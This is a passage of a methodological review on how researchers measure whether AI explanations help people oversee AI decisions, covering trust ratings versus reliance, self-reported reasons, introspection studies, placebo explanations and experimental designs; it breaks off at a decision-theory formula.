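Ratings and behaviour seemed to move in opposite directions in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), a small study in which 80 people decided whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last. Participants read the lyrics and heard 20 seconds of each song. They then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. The AI was simulated and was right on exactly half of the songs. For 40 participants, each prediction came with a "bogus explanation". The researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and had ChatGPT write a rationale in which that line was the main reason for the prediction. These texts were plausible but had nothing to do with how the predictions arose, much like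 the placebo explanations that other experiments use as a control condition.

People given bogus explanations followed the AI slightly less than people given none, but expressed slightly less distrust of it. Seven of the 40 with explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. On a trust questionnaire running from −2 to 2, the group with explanations had a median score of −0.22 and the other group −0.55.

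This evidence is only suggestive, because none of the differences between the groups in switching or in views of the AI was statistically significant. Only 31 of the 80 people filled in the optional trust questionnaire, and they may not be typical of the rest. On average, both groups switched in 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The group with explanations had also done better before seeing any predictions (70% correct against 63%), so they had less reason to change their minds. The ratings were also inconsistent, since more people in the group with explanations answered "very unlikely" when asked whether the AI might predict that year's winner.

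### One-step and two-step decisions at work

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger follow-up experiment by the same team. They recruited 300 people online, of whom 298 finished, and asked them to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants used a table of grades, family background and tuition debts to decide whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave a prediction for every student and was wrong on four.

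In the one-step version of the experiment, people saw the prediction immediately. In the two-step version, they first made their own decision, then saw the prediction and decided again. Half of each group got an explanation, which listed the three facts about the student that best fitted the prediction and highlighted them in the table. At the end, everyone filled in a trust questionnaire.

Trust scores correlated at 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI. Agreement is an ambiguous measure of reliance, but in the two-step version the researchers could also count how often people gave up their own answer when the AI disagreed, and trust correlated at 0.25 with that too. Two measures of the same thing should usually correlate at 0.5 or 0.7 at least, so Spillner and colleagues treat reported trust and reliance as separate constructs that influence each other. They did not find the outright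 reversal that the Eurovision results had suggested.

The choice of measure would have changed the study's conclusion about explanations:

| | Trust without explanations (1 to 5) | Trust with explanations (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Two-step | 3.20 | 3.34 |

A researcher using only the questionnaire could have reported that explanations build trust after running only the two-step version, or the opposite after running only the one-step version. Explanations had no detectable effect on behaviour, but the number of steps did. The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high in the two-step version, although the extra step had no overall effect on reported trust. Participants who felt they knew little about the subject reported lower trust but relied on the AI about as much as the others.

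The stakes were imaginary, and the differences in trust were small. The correlations show only whether people who trusted the AI more also followed it more, not whether they were better or worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### What ratings can predict

Defenders of ratings can argue that most of these experiments hold ratings to too high a standard. A trust score may be a poor guide to what a clinician does with one scan but a better guide to whether the clinician switches the system on at all, because both the score and that choice are about the system in general. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, calls trust crucial for the adoption of automation. This is plausible, and it matters because an explanation that nobody will use cannot improve oversight. To test it, researchers would have to compare ratings with whether people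 later keep using the system when they are free to stop.

Some studies find a stronger link between trust ratings and reliance. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, trust ratings correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18% of the differences between people. But people who trusted the AI less made more use of the underlying evidence. "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed," one of them wrote. Checking the evidence is good practice for an overseer, so a higher trust score isn't necessarily a better result.

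Better questionnaires would help to some extent. *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (2023) found that single trust ratings after each trial were only weakly related to an established trust questionnaire (a correlation of about 0.21 in magnitude). A study that asks one question about trust may therefore measure something rather different from a study that uses a full scale. Established scales also have problems. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most commonly used trust questionnaire on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. They found that its questions measured trust and distrust separately, although researchers had been adding them into one score. This kind of validation makes ratings better measures of attitude, but not measures of error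 detection. The weak correlations in the workplace experiment were found with a multi-item questionnaire.

The link may also depend on how good the explanation is. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw a language model's explanations got 72.5% right and gave the highest ratings for clarity and understanding, while those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right. Confidence tracked accuracy for the Ms. Pac-Man video, the one explanation that clearly worked. When people in the entrance-exam study rated the arguments for and against an answer as helpful, they judged 64% of the answers correctly, compared with 51% when they didn't. With the reasoning text, they judged fewer answers correctly when they rated it as helpful than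 when they didn't.

This is probably the best case for ratings, but researchers still need the behavioural test. If ratings are informative only when the explanation is good, researchers first have to find out whether it is good.

### When a rating belongs in an oversight study

A rating can be the main outcome when the claim is about experience, for example that nurses find one format less tiring than another. In a study of oversight, it is better used as a second measure. Suppose clinicians with a heatmap reject more wrong diagnoses without rejecting more right ones, but rate the heatmap as exhausting. The hospital should then expect them to stop looking at it on busy shifts, which it could not have predicted from the accuracy figures alone. If satisfaction rises but the clinicians catch no more errors, the heatmap may be making them comfortable with a system they are not really checking.

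Confidence ratings for single answers are especially useful if researchers also score the answers. Overseers often have to choose which cases to escalate, and they will tend to escalate the ones they feel unsure about. That works only if they feel less sure about the cases they are likely to get wrong. The Ms. Pac-Man study recorded both confidence and correctness, so it could show that this held for the video but not for the sentence.

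Ratings of trust or helpfulness cannot be the main outcome in a study of whether an explanation helps people catch errors or know when to rely on an AI. Neither can people's stated reasons for accepting an answer, because those are also self-reports.

Some papers give ratings the names of behaviour, so readers have to check what was measured. The Eurovision paper calls its trust questionnaire a self-report, then includes it among its "behavioral measures". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation of 0.425 as the fact-checking study, but calls the trust score "subjective reliance". The finding that subjective reliance predicts reliance then sounds like a link between two measures of one behaviour, although one of them is a questionnaire. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial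 decisions, tested a hypothesis about "differences in reliance" by asking people after use how far they intended to rely on each.

Some researchers also label behaviour as trust, calling reliance "behavioural trust" or "demonstrated trust". This makes an increase sound good even if people are accepting more wrong answers. The methods section usually shows whether a study measured ratings, where participants mark a point on a scale, or behaviour, where they accept or reject particular answers from the AI.

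## Asking people why they trusted an answer

Researchers can ask participants what made them accept one particular answer, rather than asking them to rate an AI in general. This is still self-report, but it looks more like evidence about explanations because participants name a cause. Researchers often use a forced-choice reason question, which makes participants pick one reason from a fixed list. For example, a clinician who accepted a diagnosis of pneumonia might choose between "the heatmap was convincing", "it matched my own reading", "I trust this system" and "other". In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), participants picked one of four reasons for their trust. They chose the explanation in about 65% of responses, both when the AI's answer was right and when it was wrong.

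There are several reasons to doubt that people accurately report what caused their decisions, so figures like this don't establish that explanations cause most decisions to accept an AI's answer.

### Problems with the list

A list of possible reasons suggests answers. A clinician may not have thought about the heatmap until it appeared as an option, and it sounds like a respectable reason in a study about heatmaps. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a classic psychology paper on how well people can report their own thinking, describes an experiment that shows how much suggesting a reason can change what people say. The researchers had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things, such as a detergent. On average, memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as Tide for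 the detergent, from 10% to 20%. When asked an open question about why they had given each answer, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all could remember them. When asked directly whether the pairs had had an effect, about a third said that they probably had.

The direct question did more than help people remember. For some of the words, far more students said the pairs had influenced them than could have been influenced.

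A forced choice also makes people pick one reason when several worked together. Suppose the clinician half suspects pneumonia, and the heatmap then highlights the spot that looked suspicious. Neither the suspicion nor the heatmap alone would have convinced the clinician to trust the answer, but the clinician can tick only one. Because the percentages add up to 100, adding an option to the list can also lower the share for "explanation" even if people decide the same way as before.

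Many lists of reasons don't include "I don't know" as an option. "Other" doesn't replace it, because it means the participant had a reason that wasn't listed. People who have no idea why they accepted an answer must guess, and researchers then count those guesses the same as confident reports.

The wording of the options can also affect the result. Someone who found the heatmap clear but had already decided to accept the answer could honestly tick "the explanation was convincing", but not "I would have rejected the answer without the explanation", which is much closer to what the researcher wants to know. The order of the options may matter as well, so researchers can shuffle it for each participant. They can also allow several reasons and add "I don't know". Even then, the responses are useful only if participants know what persuaded them.

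### Do people know what moved them?

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often do not know what influenced their judgments. In one experiment, they asked 52 passers-by to say which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

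Another of their experiments is closer to research on explanations because it removed something from a text. In it, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Of those who read the passage, 86% said it increased the emotional impact of the extract. But students who read the shorter version rated the impact almost exactly the same.

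Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions from general beliefs about what tends to influence people. Students who had not seen the passage predicted nearly the same effect as those who had seen it reported. If this is right, participants may name an AI's explanation because they expect explanations to persuade people, whether or not it influenced them. Their reports would sometimes be correct, but only because the general belief happened to be true in their case.

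The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They may also have been right that something else mattered more to them. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, concluded that the review of earlier research was selective and that the experiments did not rule out participants responding to what the researchers seemed to expect.

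*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that readers of the stocking experiment confuse the process of deciding with its causes. A shopper could accurately report comparing the fabrics and picking the one that seemed best, without knowing that its position had made it seem best. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't justify the forced-choice reason question, because whether a heatmap changes decisions is a question about causes.

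A later line of experiments tests whether people notice when they are explaining a choice they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. According to a summary in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, in three of the 15 rounds the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants failed to point out 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

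Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. Other researchers have since found it in consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of medical symptoms. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes earlier comparisons in which the reasons people gave for swapped choices were about as certain, specific and emotional as their reasons for real choices. A researcher therefore can't pick out the invented reasons by how convincing they sound.

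*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) disputes that people are blind to the swaps. It reports two experiments, with 64 people in total, that used a computer instead of a card trick. In the first, eight of the 30 choices led to the wrong picture. Participants often noticed a swap but admitted it only later, and their pupils widened at swapped pictures whether or not they reported them. Grassi and colleagues think people hesitate to speak up, for example because they suspect they pressed the wrong key. The pupil data are less conclusive than the later admissions, because a pupil can react to something the person isn't aware of, and few participants had swaps that they never reported.

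This criticism suggests that people are more self-aware, but their stated reasons are no more reliable. If Grassi and colleagues are right, participants knowingly gave reasons for choices they had not made because that was easier than objecting.

The best recent evidence that introspection can be accurate comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each with nine attributes, such as a home's size or kitchen quality. They then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute,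 which is easy to report, but the correlations were only slightly lower without them. Other people who had seen all of a participant's choices described the weights less accurately, so participants were probably not just inferring the weights from their own behaviour.

People can therefore have good insight into how they weigh clearly labelled facts over many similar choices. Explaining one decision to accept an AI's answer is different. The AI's explanation may influence someone through its content, but also its length or confident tone, which nobody lists as attributes. Researchers could still use Morris and colleagues' method by varying the explanation over many decisions, estimating its effect on each person, and checking whether the people who report the most influence are the ones it influenced most.

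### An invented example

In a hypothetical study of an AI that gives written rationales, 65% of participants say the explanation persuaded them to accept the answer. The researchers also remove the explanation for a randomly chosen half of the participants. Of those who see the explanation, 70% accept the AI's answer, compared with 66% of those who don't. Assume the groups are large enough that chance plays no part in the difference.

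Out of every 1,000 people who see the explanation, 700 accept the answer and 650 say that the explanation persuaded them. But judging by the other group, about 660 of those 1,000 would have accepted the answer without the explanation, so it added only about 40 acceptances.

The explanation could have changed more than 40 minds if it persuaded some people and put others off. But it can't have turned more than 340 people from rejecting the answer to accepting it, because only 340 out of 1,000 would have rejected it without the explanation. To persuade all 340, the explanation would also have had to put off 300 people who would otherwise have accepted the answer. Even in this far-fetched case, at least 310 of the 650 people who said the explanation had persuaded them were wrong, if "persuaded" means that they would have rejected the answer without it.

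The forced-choice question measures which of several considerations people think best justifies their decision, while randomly removing the explanation measures whether their decision would have been different without it. The two figures can be far apart even if everyone answers honestly and without confusion. Someone who already thought the answer was right, and then read a good argument for it, might well say that the argument was persuasive.

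The error can go in either direction, so no correction factor could turn one figure into the other. In the stocking experiment, no one named position, although it had a large effect. With the passage from the novel, 86% of people reported an effect that the researchers could not find.

### A fact-checking study that allowed several reasons

*Show me the evidence*, the experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, avoided some of the problems with forced choice and recorded what people did. Each of its 208 online participants assessed eight real claims from fact-checking websites, most of them unfamiliar. A language model had judged each claim true or false, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants saw the verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage, and a text labelled as an explanation. They could also click to open the two documents the model had based its verdict on.

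The researchers randomly assigned participants to three kinds of text. One gave reasons for the verdict, and another gave reasons for the AI's level of certainty, such as a conflict between the two documents. The third, the control, only restated the verdict and the certainty score. After each decision, participants ticked all the sources of information they had used.

| | Verdict and certainty restated | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
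|---|---|---|---|
| Said they used the explanation | 34% | 61% | 59% |
| Said they used the evidence | 68% | 71% | 65% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Accepted right verdicts | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Accepted wrong verdicts | 36% | 39% | 32% |

Across all groups, participants said they used the evidence in 68% of decisions, the explanation in 52%, the verdict itself in 41%, the certainty score in 31% and their own knowledge in 20%. These add up to 212%, so people named about two sources per decision on average. A question that allowed only one would have lost more than half of these answers. People probably rely on their own knowledge more in ordinary use, because the instructions told participants to consider only the information provided and to treat every claim as new.

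People were much more likely to say they had used the explanation when it contained reasons, but those reasons had no detectable effect on whether they accepted the AI's verdict. This is much like the invented example, except that the study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

The control group ticked "AI explanation" in 34% of decisions, although the text it saw gave no reasons. Some of these participants may have meant the certainty score, which the text repeated. Still, the other groups, which ticked the option in about 60% of decisions, may sometimes have ticked it just because it was on the list.

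The record of clicks also showed that people given written explanations were much less likely to open all the evidence. Because the researchers had assigned the explanations at random, these must have caused most or all of the difference. Yet all three groups said they had used the evidence about equally often. The two measures are not strictly comparable, since someone can open one document and base a decision on it. But if the researchers had collected only the stated reasons, they could have concluded that explanations did not affect how people used the evidence.

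In this study, less checking did not lead people to accept noticeably more wrong verdicts. The documents were short and the explanations referred to them directly. The researchers warn that people might find selective quoting harder to notice when the documents are longer or more complex.

Jingyi Sun, who co-wrote the paper, reprinted it in a 2026 doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Both describe the same experiment with the same 208 people, so the thesis results do not count as a replication.

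### The option to do more research

Participants in the fact-checking study imagined that their job was to publish assessments of claims, and chose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research" rather than calling each claim true or false. This is closer to many oversight jobs than a choice between accepting and rejecting an answer. A clinician who doubts a diagnosis, for example, can ask a colleague or order another scan. It also reduces the role of luck, because when unsure participants have to accept or reject, a correct guess looks the same as spotting an error.

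People who chose more research then said whether they did so because they thought the AI was wrong, because they needed more information or for another reason. The main results combine these answers, so they don't show how often people recognised an error and how often they were just unsure. Doubt can be enough for an overseer, because choosing more research for either reason stops a wrong verdict from going out unchecked.

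Participants sent 64% of the wrong verdicts for more research, along with 27% of the right ones. Whether that is good oversight depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it were wrong on 50 of 1,000 claims instead of half of them, and people behaved the same way, they would send on 32 wrong verdicts and about 250 right ones. Staff doing the extra research would find an error in roughly one case out of nine, and might soon start to rush. People might also send on fewer verdicts when errors are rare.

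Participants gave up nothing by deferring, and nobody did the extra research, so the study can't show how many errors that research would have caught. A follow-up could limit how many claims each person may defer, then have someone investigate those claims and count the errors that remain. Participants would then have to choose which doubts were worth acting on, as overseers with limited time do.

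### Open questions and thinking aloud

An open question, such as "How did you decide?", doesn't suggest particular reasons and can reveal some that the researchers had not considered. In the fact-checking study, the researchers had deliberately removed the names of the sources, and people complained that they did not know who had written the evidence. Some tried to guess from the format or the language, and some treated statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. None of these clues was on the list of information sources. One participant also described a use for explanations that a ticked box would not have shown, writing that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

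Researchers can follow up such answers with an experiment, for example by adding statistics to some documents and not others. Open answers alone are a poor guide to how common or strong an influence is, because people mention what comes to mind, which may not be what influenced them. The students, for example, could remember the word pairs but did not mention them. Someone also has to sort the answers into categories. In the fact-checking study, two researchers did this separately and then resolved their differences.

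In a think-aloud study, people talk while they work on the task, so they have less time to forget or to invent a reason. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust what people say. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's scepticism with Ericsson and Simon's 1984 argument that verbal reports are a rich source of data when combined with other evidence.

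Speaking can also change how people think. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud while judging the fat content of food, eight preferred the explanations with example photographs and ten found them easier to understand. Their answers resembled those of the crowd workers who did the proxy task rather than those of the crowd workers who made the same decisions silently. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that having to talk about the explanations made people study them more carefully.

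This evidence is only suggestive, because the study had just 11 participants, mostly graduate students, who may simply have differed from the crowd workers. If thinking aloud does make people study the explanation, it has the same weakness as a proxy task that forces them to. It also doesn't remove the gap between what people say and what they do. Many of the 11 said the example photographs made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with more of the AI's wrong answers when they saw them.

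Think-aloud sessions are very useful for finding problems before a study starts. The fact-checking researchers first asked participants whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. In three think-aloud sessions, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Two further participants paid more attention to the AI. The change helped the researchers study explanations, but it also means that the share of people who said they used the explanation comes from a task designed to draw attention to the AI. People may use explanations less when they can judge a claim directly.

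### Reading time, clicks and eye tracking

Researchers can also measure attention without asking about it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, recorded how long 283 people took to reconsider after seeing an AI's suggestion. They used the two-step version of the team's student drop-out task, in most cases with an explanation. (Some of the participants were probably also in the team's later paper on that task, so the two papers are not fully independent.)

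Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanations in 45% of cases, although the researchers had assumed that people would read them. In one round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction inside an explanation, telling participants to choose the option that was clearly wrong. Of those who passed an ordinary attention check at the end, 87% did not follow the hidden instruction.

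Spillner and colleagues first took this to mean that almost nobody was taking the task seriously, but the rest of the data did not fit. Participants who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds. The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Participants generally spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them. They seem to have read closely when they had a reason to, and this case gave them little. Some may even have read the instruction and ignored it because it asked for an answer they knew was wrong.

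The pattern is worrying for oversight when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake. The clinician will probably only glance at the explanation, even though it might contain the one clue that both are wrong.

A very short response time can rule out careful reading of a long text. A long one is harder to interpret, because the person may be checking the explanation, struggling to understand it, or thinking about a difficult case. Difficulty could explain why the slowest answers were the least accurate. Reading for longer may not improve judgement either. People took about four times as long with a written explanation as with none. The explanations may not account for the whole difference, because the team tested them in a later round with a different AI model. When the AI disagreed with them, participants with no experience of AI who saw written explanations switched to its answer 77%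 of the time if it was right and 73% if it was wrong.

Clicks show that someone opened an explanation or a document, but not that they read it. How often people click also depends heavily on convenience. In the fact-checking study, the evidence was one click away on the same screen, and all but three of the 208 participants opened some of it. In an earlier experiment, cited in the paper as a contrast, people clicked on an AI's links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time. A low click rate might therefore mean that people don't want to check, or just that checking is inconvenient.

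A heatmap is usually on the screen already, so there is no click to record. An eye tracker can show whether a clinician looked at it and for how long, but not whether the clinician understood it or would have decided differently without it. A long look may mean only that the coloured patch was puzzling. Eye tracking is also hard to do well. Grassi and colleagues had to exclude six of the 41 people in their first experiment from the pupil analysis because the recordings were missing or poor. People who know that a camera is following their eyes may also look more carefully than usual. Spillner and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem, since almost any test of whether people read explanations could encourage them to read more.

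These measures can rule out some causes. If a clinician never looked at the coloured patch, its location can't have affected the diagnosis. But knowing that the system offers an explanation might still have reassured the clinician. Spillner and colleagues note that people often take the presence of an AI's citation into account without looking at what the source contains. An explanation that nobody reads could still make people more likely to accept the answer. Researchers could detect this effect only by comparing their decisions with those of people who don't get the explanation.

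## Comparing decisions with and without an explanation

When researchers compare people's decisions with and without an explanation, the result depends heavily on what the group without one sees. That group might get no AI at all, the AI's answer alone, or the answer with empty text in place of an explanation.

### Five conditions

A complete experiment has five conditions, and leaving one out makes a particular question unanswerable.

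| Condition | What the study cannot show without it |
|---|---|
| Person alone | Whether the AI helps the person at all |
| AI alone | Whether the person improves on the AI |
| Person with the AI's answer | Whether a gain comes from the explanation or from the answer |
| Person with the answer and a placebo explanation | Whether the content of the explanation matters, or only its presence |
| Person with the answer and the real explanation | Whether the explanation has any effect |

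Lai and Tan (2019) included all five in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. Crowd workers read hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or deceptive. Half the reviews came from a travel website, and other crowd workers had made up the rest. Each group had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The heatmap shaded the ten words that had the most weight in the AI's answer, but didn't show whether each word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive".

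| What people saw with the review | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The answer and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| *AI alone* | *87.0%* |

A researcher who compared the heatmap group only with people working alone would credit the heatmap with a 21-point gain, even though about half of that gain came from the AI's answer.

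In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 100 students solved visual puzzles in groups of 20. Those working alone got 24.6% right, and the groups with an AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The study found no reliable difference between seeing only the AI's answer and seeing it with a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each option. Comparing an explanation group only with the students working alone could therefore have credited the explanation with a gain that may have come from the AI's answer. Groups of 20 are too small, however, to rule out a moderate difference between the AI groups. Those groups also saw answers from different models. Each group saw six right answers and four wrong ones, but some groups' errors may have been easier to catch. A clean comparison would show every AI group the same answers to the same puzzles.

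In the same researchers' experiment with law school admission questions, a language model's explanations helped a great deal. People who saw only the AI's answer would have been right more often if they had always accepted it. Because no group worked alone, the results don't show whether the answer helped a little and the explanation much more, or whether the answer alone distracted people and part of the explanation's apparent benefit was to undo that harm. The study did include explanations written by human experts, the baseline that Doshi-Velez and Kim had called for, and people did worse with those (55.5% right) than with the language model's (72.5%).

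The AI-alone condition needs no participants, since researchers can score the AI's answers on the study's own cases. In the hotel experiment, this comparison makes the heatmap result look much less impressive, because anyone who accepted every AI answer would have scored about 87%. Human oversight can be worthwhile even if it lowers overall accuracy, for instance when the few errors people catch are the most dangerous ones. But the study would then have to show that people catch those errors.

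### Placebo explanations

Even when both groups see the same answers, an explanation could change decisions simply by being there. Researchers can test for this with placebo explanations, which look real but contain no relevant information.

The idea of placebo explanations goes back to a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience. Eiband and colleagues applied it to AI explanations in 2019, in a small study of a prototype app that recommended healthy food. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that real and placebo explanations raised participants' ratings of the app's trustworthiness by similar amounts. Shymanski's team then ran two experiments that also measured performance.

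In the first, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, crowd workers practised chess puzzles and then solved new ones without help. When they made a wrong move in practice, an AI agent recommended the right one. One group also got a real explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", another got a placebo, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got only the recommendation. *Beyond Satisfaction* used the same three conditions with 189 people, 63 in each group. They had to choose the best age for someone to start claiming a US state pension, and everyone saw the best age after each practice case. The placebo was that filing at that age "produces the most benefits in the long run", while one real explanation was that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments.

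| Result in the test without help | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Average error in pension age (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both experiments, people given real explanations did clearly better than people given placebos. Chess scores did not differ reliably between people given real explanations and people given none. Neither did errors in pension age, although real explanations earned people significantly larger bonuses. With the placebo as the only control, the benefit of real explanations would have looked larger and more certain. One reason to include both controls is that a placebo takes time to read and may distract people, so it can slightly harm their performance and make real explanations look better.

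People in the pension experiment were about equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were real or empty, so their ratings did not show which explanations were better. Neither experiment found that explanations made people more satisfied than having none, although the team had expected almost any explanation to do so. Interruptions may be part of the reason. In the chess experiment, the rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever a message appeared, which may have annoyed people.

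Both experiments have weaknesses. In the chess study, the researchers dropped attempts that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes, which removed 163 of the 371 test attempts. Explanations could have affected who finished, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. In the pension study, the researchers concluded that placebos and no explanation were equivalent because the difference in error was reliably less than half a year. But real explanations beat no explanation by only 0.35 years, so an effect as large as theirs would also have counted as equivalent to no explanation.

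More importantly for oversight, these experiments measured learning. Participants took the test without the AI, so they had no AI answers to accept or reject. A placebo explanation could teach people nothing and still make them accept more of an AI's answers. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Pias and colleagues in which placebo explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI.

A placebo explanation should match the real one in length, format and tone, or the comparison will also measure the effects of those differences. Empty text is fairly easy to write because it can restate what people already know. A placebo heatmap is harder to make because it has to highlight something, and random highlighting can land on a useful word by accident or draw attention away from one. Shymanski and colleagues count random and misleading explanations as a separate category and think they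 are generally unsuitable as a baseline. For X-rays, a heatmap from another patient's scan would look realistic, but if it highlighted an area outside the lungs, the clinician would notice, and the study would be testing the reaction to an obviously faulty explanation.

### The same people or different people

In a between-person design, each participant sees only one condition. Lai and Tan used this design and let each crowd worker take part only once. This prevents experience of one condition from affecting decisions in another, but people differ a lot in ability, and those differences can hide the effect of an explanation unless the groups are large.

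In a within-person design, the same people work under several conditions, so each person serves as their own comparison. This usually takes far fewer participants, which helps when they are hard to recruit, as radiologists are. The drawback is carry-over, where one condition affects behaviour in the next. A clinician who reads 50 scans with heatmaps may learn to check the lower left lung and keep doing so after the heatmaps are removed. This would inflate their performance without heatmaps, and the study would underestimate the heatmaps' effect. Fatigue and practice also build up over a session.

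Researchers usually have half of the participants start with each condition. This balances out practice and fatigue, but not lasting learning, because people who see heatmaps first keep whatever they learned from them when the heatmaps are removed. Researchers can check for this by analysing only the first half of each session, but this compares different people and leaves a smaller sample. They also need different cases for each condition, since people may remember a scan, and should swap which cases go with which condition across participants.

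### Revealing the answer before the explanation

A staged reveal splits one decision into steps so researchers can see what each piece of information changes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* used it with 27 master's students, who had to find the missing panel in a visual pattern. They first chose an answer on their own, then could revise it after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was a heatmap in one half of the session and a written rationale in the other. Participants also rated their confidence at each step.

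| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised accuracy by about 13 points, and the researchers detected no further change after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation. Explanations could have helped people reject wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones, and these effects could cancel out in the average. The researchers checked for this in 206 trials. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

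With only 27 people, the study could have missed modest effects. It also shows why within-person designs need to account for the order of conditions. Early in the session, participants who had started with written explanations got 43.1% right, compared with 20.0% for those who had started with heatmaps. The researchers draw no strong conclusion from this. The written explanations may have taught people something, or the better puzzle solvers may have happened to start with them.

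The last step of a staged reveal gives people an explanation, but also more time and another chance to think. Nobody in this study got a third look without an explanation, or with a placebo, so the extra confidence may have had nothing to do with the content of the explanations. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Quality Without Usefulness* that the mere presence of text could raise confidence, though they tested language models rather than people. Researchers could test this in people by randomly assigning them to receive the real explanation, a placebo, or only the chance to reconsider at the last step.

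A staged reveal also changes the decision. In ordinary use, the diagnosis and the heatmap appear together, and the heatmap may affect whether the clinician takes the diagnosis seriously. In a staged reveal, participants have already responded to the AI's answer before they see the explanation, and may not want to change their minds again. The number of steps can matter a lot, as in the student drop-out experiment, where people were more likely to accept wrong predictions if they had first answered alone. The design works well for measuring what an explanation adds once someone has considered the answer, but it may not show the effect of seeing both together.

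### How much could an explanation add?

If a heatmap makes no difference to people's decisions, the heatmap may be poor, people may not know how to use it, or their decisions may have had no room to improve. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to distinguish these possibilities using decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty.

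Their framework describes a decision using four elements. The state is a fact the person doesn't know, such as whether the patient has a disease. The actions are the available choices, such as doing a biopsy or not. The utility is a score for each combination of action and state, so missing a disease can score lower than doing an unnecessary biopsy. The signals are everything the person sees before choosing, which here are the scan, the AI's diagnosis and the heatmap.

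Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how often each signal goes with each state. For any signal, this reasoner works out the probability of each state and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The average score over all cases is the rational benchmark:

R(V) = Σ p(v) · max over a of [ Σ p(s | v) · u(a, s) ]

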